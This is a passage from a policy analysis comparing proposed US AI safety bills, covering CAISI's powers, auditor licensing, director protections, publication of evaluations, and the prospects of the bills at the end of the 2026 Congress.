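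Private testing has its own risks, because the government would still license the testers. The July FRONTIER Act required the Under Secretary to revoke an auditor's license if, for example, the auditor lost its independence from the industry or approved models that proved too dangerous without warning of the danger. Being too harsh on a company was not a listed ground. If the revised bill keeps this list, auditors will risk more by being lenient than by being harsh. The White House is also pushing companies towards outside testing. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

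The SAFE AI Act takes the opposite approach. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the bill on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and later a discussion draft.

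The SAFE AI Act would also give CAISI, the existing evaluator, the most power. CAISI could require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. CAISI now depends on companies' consent, but under the bill it could restrict some of their most valuable work. Its reports would have legal consequences, so companies and politicians would have much more reason to try to influence them.

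The table lists each proposal's main protections. Hashim and colleagues do not cover most of these protections for the three newest proposals.

| Bill | Location | Director's protection | Money | Publication | Sunset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (June substitute) | Center in NIST | None | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | Director's choice | 5 years |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Center in Commerce, not tied to NIST | None | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus fees | Summaries of private audits; no duty for the center's own tests | 3 years |
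| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Under Secretary in Commerce | None | No sum; narrow fees | Mostly by developers | Not reported |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Regulator in Commerce | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator in Commerce | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Regulator in Commerce, with powers for CAISI | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

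### Collin Burns under the bills

H.R. 9363 would not have protected Collin Burns, who lost the director's job after four days in April 2026, because the Secretary would have had the same power to replace him as under current law. The bill's requirement for suitable experience might have favored Burns, an AI researcher, over Chris Fall, the science administrator who replaced him. But the requirement is so vague that Commerce could have defended either choice, and a court would be unlikely to overrule its decision.

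The Great American AI Act draft would have given Burns a much larger budget but no more job security. The July FRONTIER Act would not have affected his post. The bill's Under Secretary would have been as easy to dismiss as Burns. The Senate would not have confirmed that official either, so the White House could again have discovered an objection only after the person started work.

Nothing in Hashim and colleagues' comparison suggests that the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act would protect the head of the regulator from removal. Courts would probably strike down such protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the regulator would bind private companies. Under the two bills that use private testers, a removal like Burns's would have mattered less, because the testing would not have depended on one Commerce employee.

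Neither H.R. 9363 nor the June draft's section on the center would even require the Secretary to tell Congress why a director had left.

### The June halt and the Fable decision

H.R. 9363 would have made the June 2026 halt to CAISI's public reports slightly harder to justify. The bill specifically gives the center's director the decision to publish, so an official who ordered a general halt would have been overriding a choice that Congress had assigned to someone else. Fall could have cited the clause, but he could not have forced anyone to follow it. The bill also says only that the director "may" publish, so a director could lawfully decide not to, even under pressure. A law that required publication within a fixed time, with written reasons for each redaction, would have prevented a general halt or at least made it openly unlawful.

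The June draft offers less here because it has no clause on publishing the center's own evaluations. It would have let the director report to Congress each year without going through the Secretary, which might have revealed the halt after some months. Under the July FRONTIER Act, developers would still have had to publish safety plans and reports on new models, but the act would not have protected CAISI's reports on Chinese models. Private auditors under the MONITOR Act or the revised FRONTIER Act might continue testing during such a halt, though whether the public would see their results depends on the final texts.

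H.R. 9363 might also have given CAISI more say over the export controls that Commerce imposed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that month. The White House would have had to include Fall in any interagency process it convened on the models, and he could have sent his test results directly to the National Security Council. That could have mattered because nobody from CAISI took part in the first White House discussions of Mythos. But officials could have argued that informal talks among people close to Trump were not an "interagency process".

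H.R. 9363 could have kept CAISI's evidence out of the decision. If Anthropic had supplied information about Fable's safeguards for a voluntary test, the bill would have barred Commerce from using it to regulate the company's related activities. If Commerce had used it anyway, Anthropic could have challenged the controls. Lutnick would therefore have had a reason to rely on other sources, such as a competitor's complaint, even if CAISI's information was better.

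The regulator bills would have made such a decision more orderly but would not have prevented it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have had to consult the Under Secretary before issuing an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, so at least one responsible official would have had to give an opinion. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to releases. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would have tested Fable 5 before its release whether or not Anthropic agreed, and the Secretary could have acted on their findings.

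The SAFE AI Act would give the Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. For up to that long, the Secretary might be able to stop a model before embedded evaluators are in place who could provide evidence on whether the decision was sound.

### The end of the Congress

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. H.R. 9363 still needed votes in the full House and the Senate. The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft, though its sponsors had moved part of it into the FRONTIER Act. In September, LegiScan still listed the July version of the FRONTIER Act as in committee. Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft with one Republican supporter.

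As in 2024, the obvious way to attempt late passage was to attach a bill to the annual defense authorization act. Hashim and colleagues' December 4 account of the three regulator bills mentions no plan to attach any of them. A short bill such as H.R. 9363 would be easier to add than a new licensing system, especially after a unanimous committee vote, but its sponsors would first have to settle the funding they postponed in June.

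Every bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same texts, but H.R. 9363 would need a new committee vote. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January. That could help Trahan and Schiff, and it would free the House from the Republican leadership's rules on new spending. Trump could still veto any bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.
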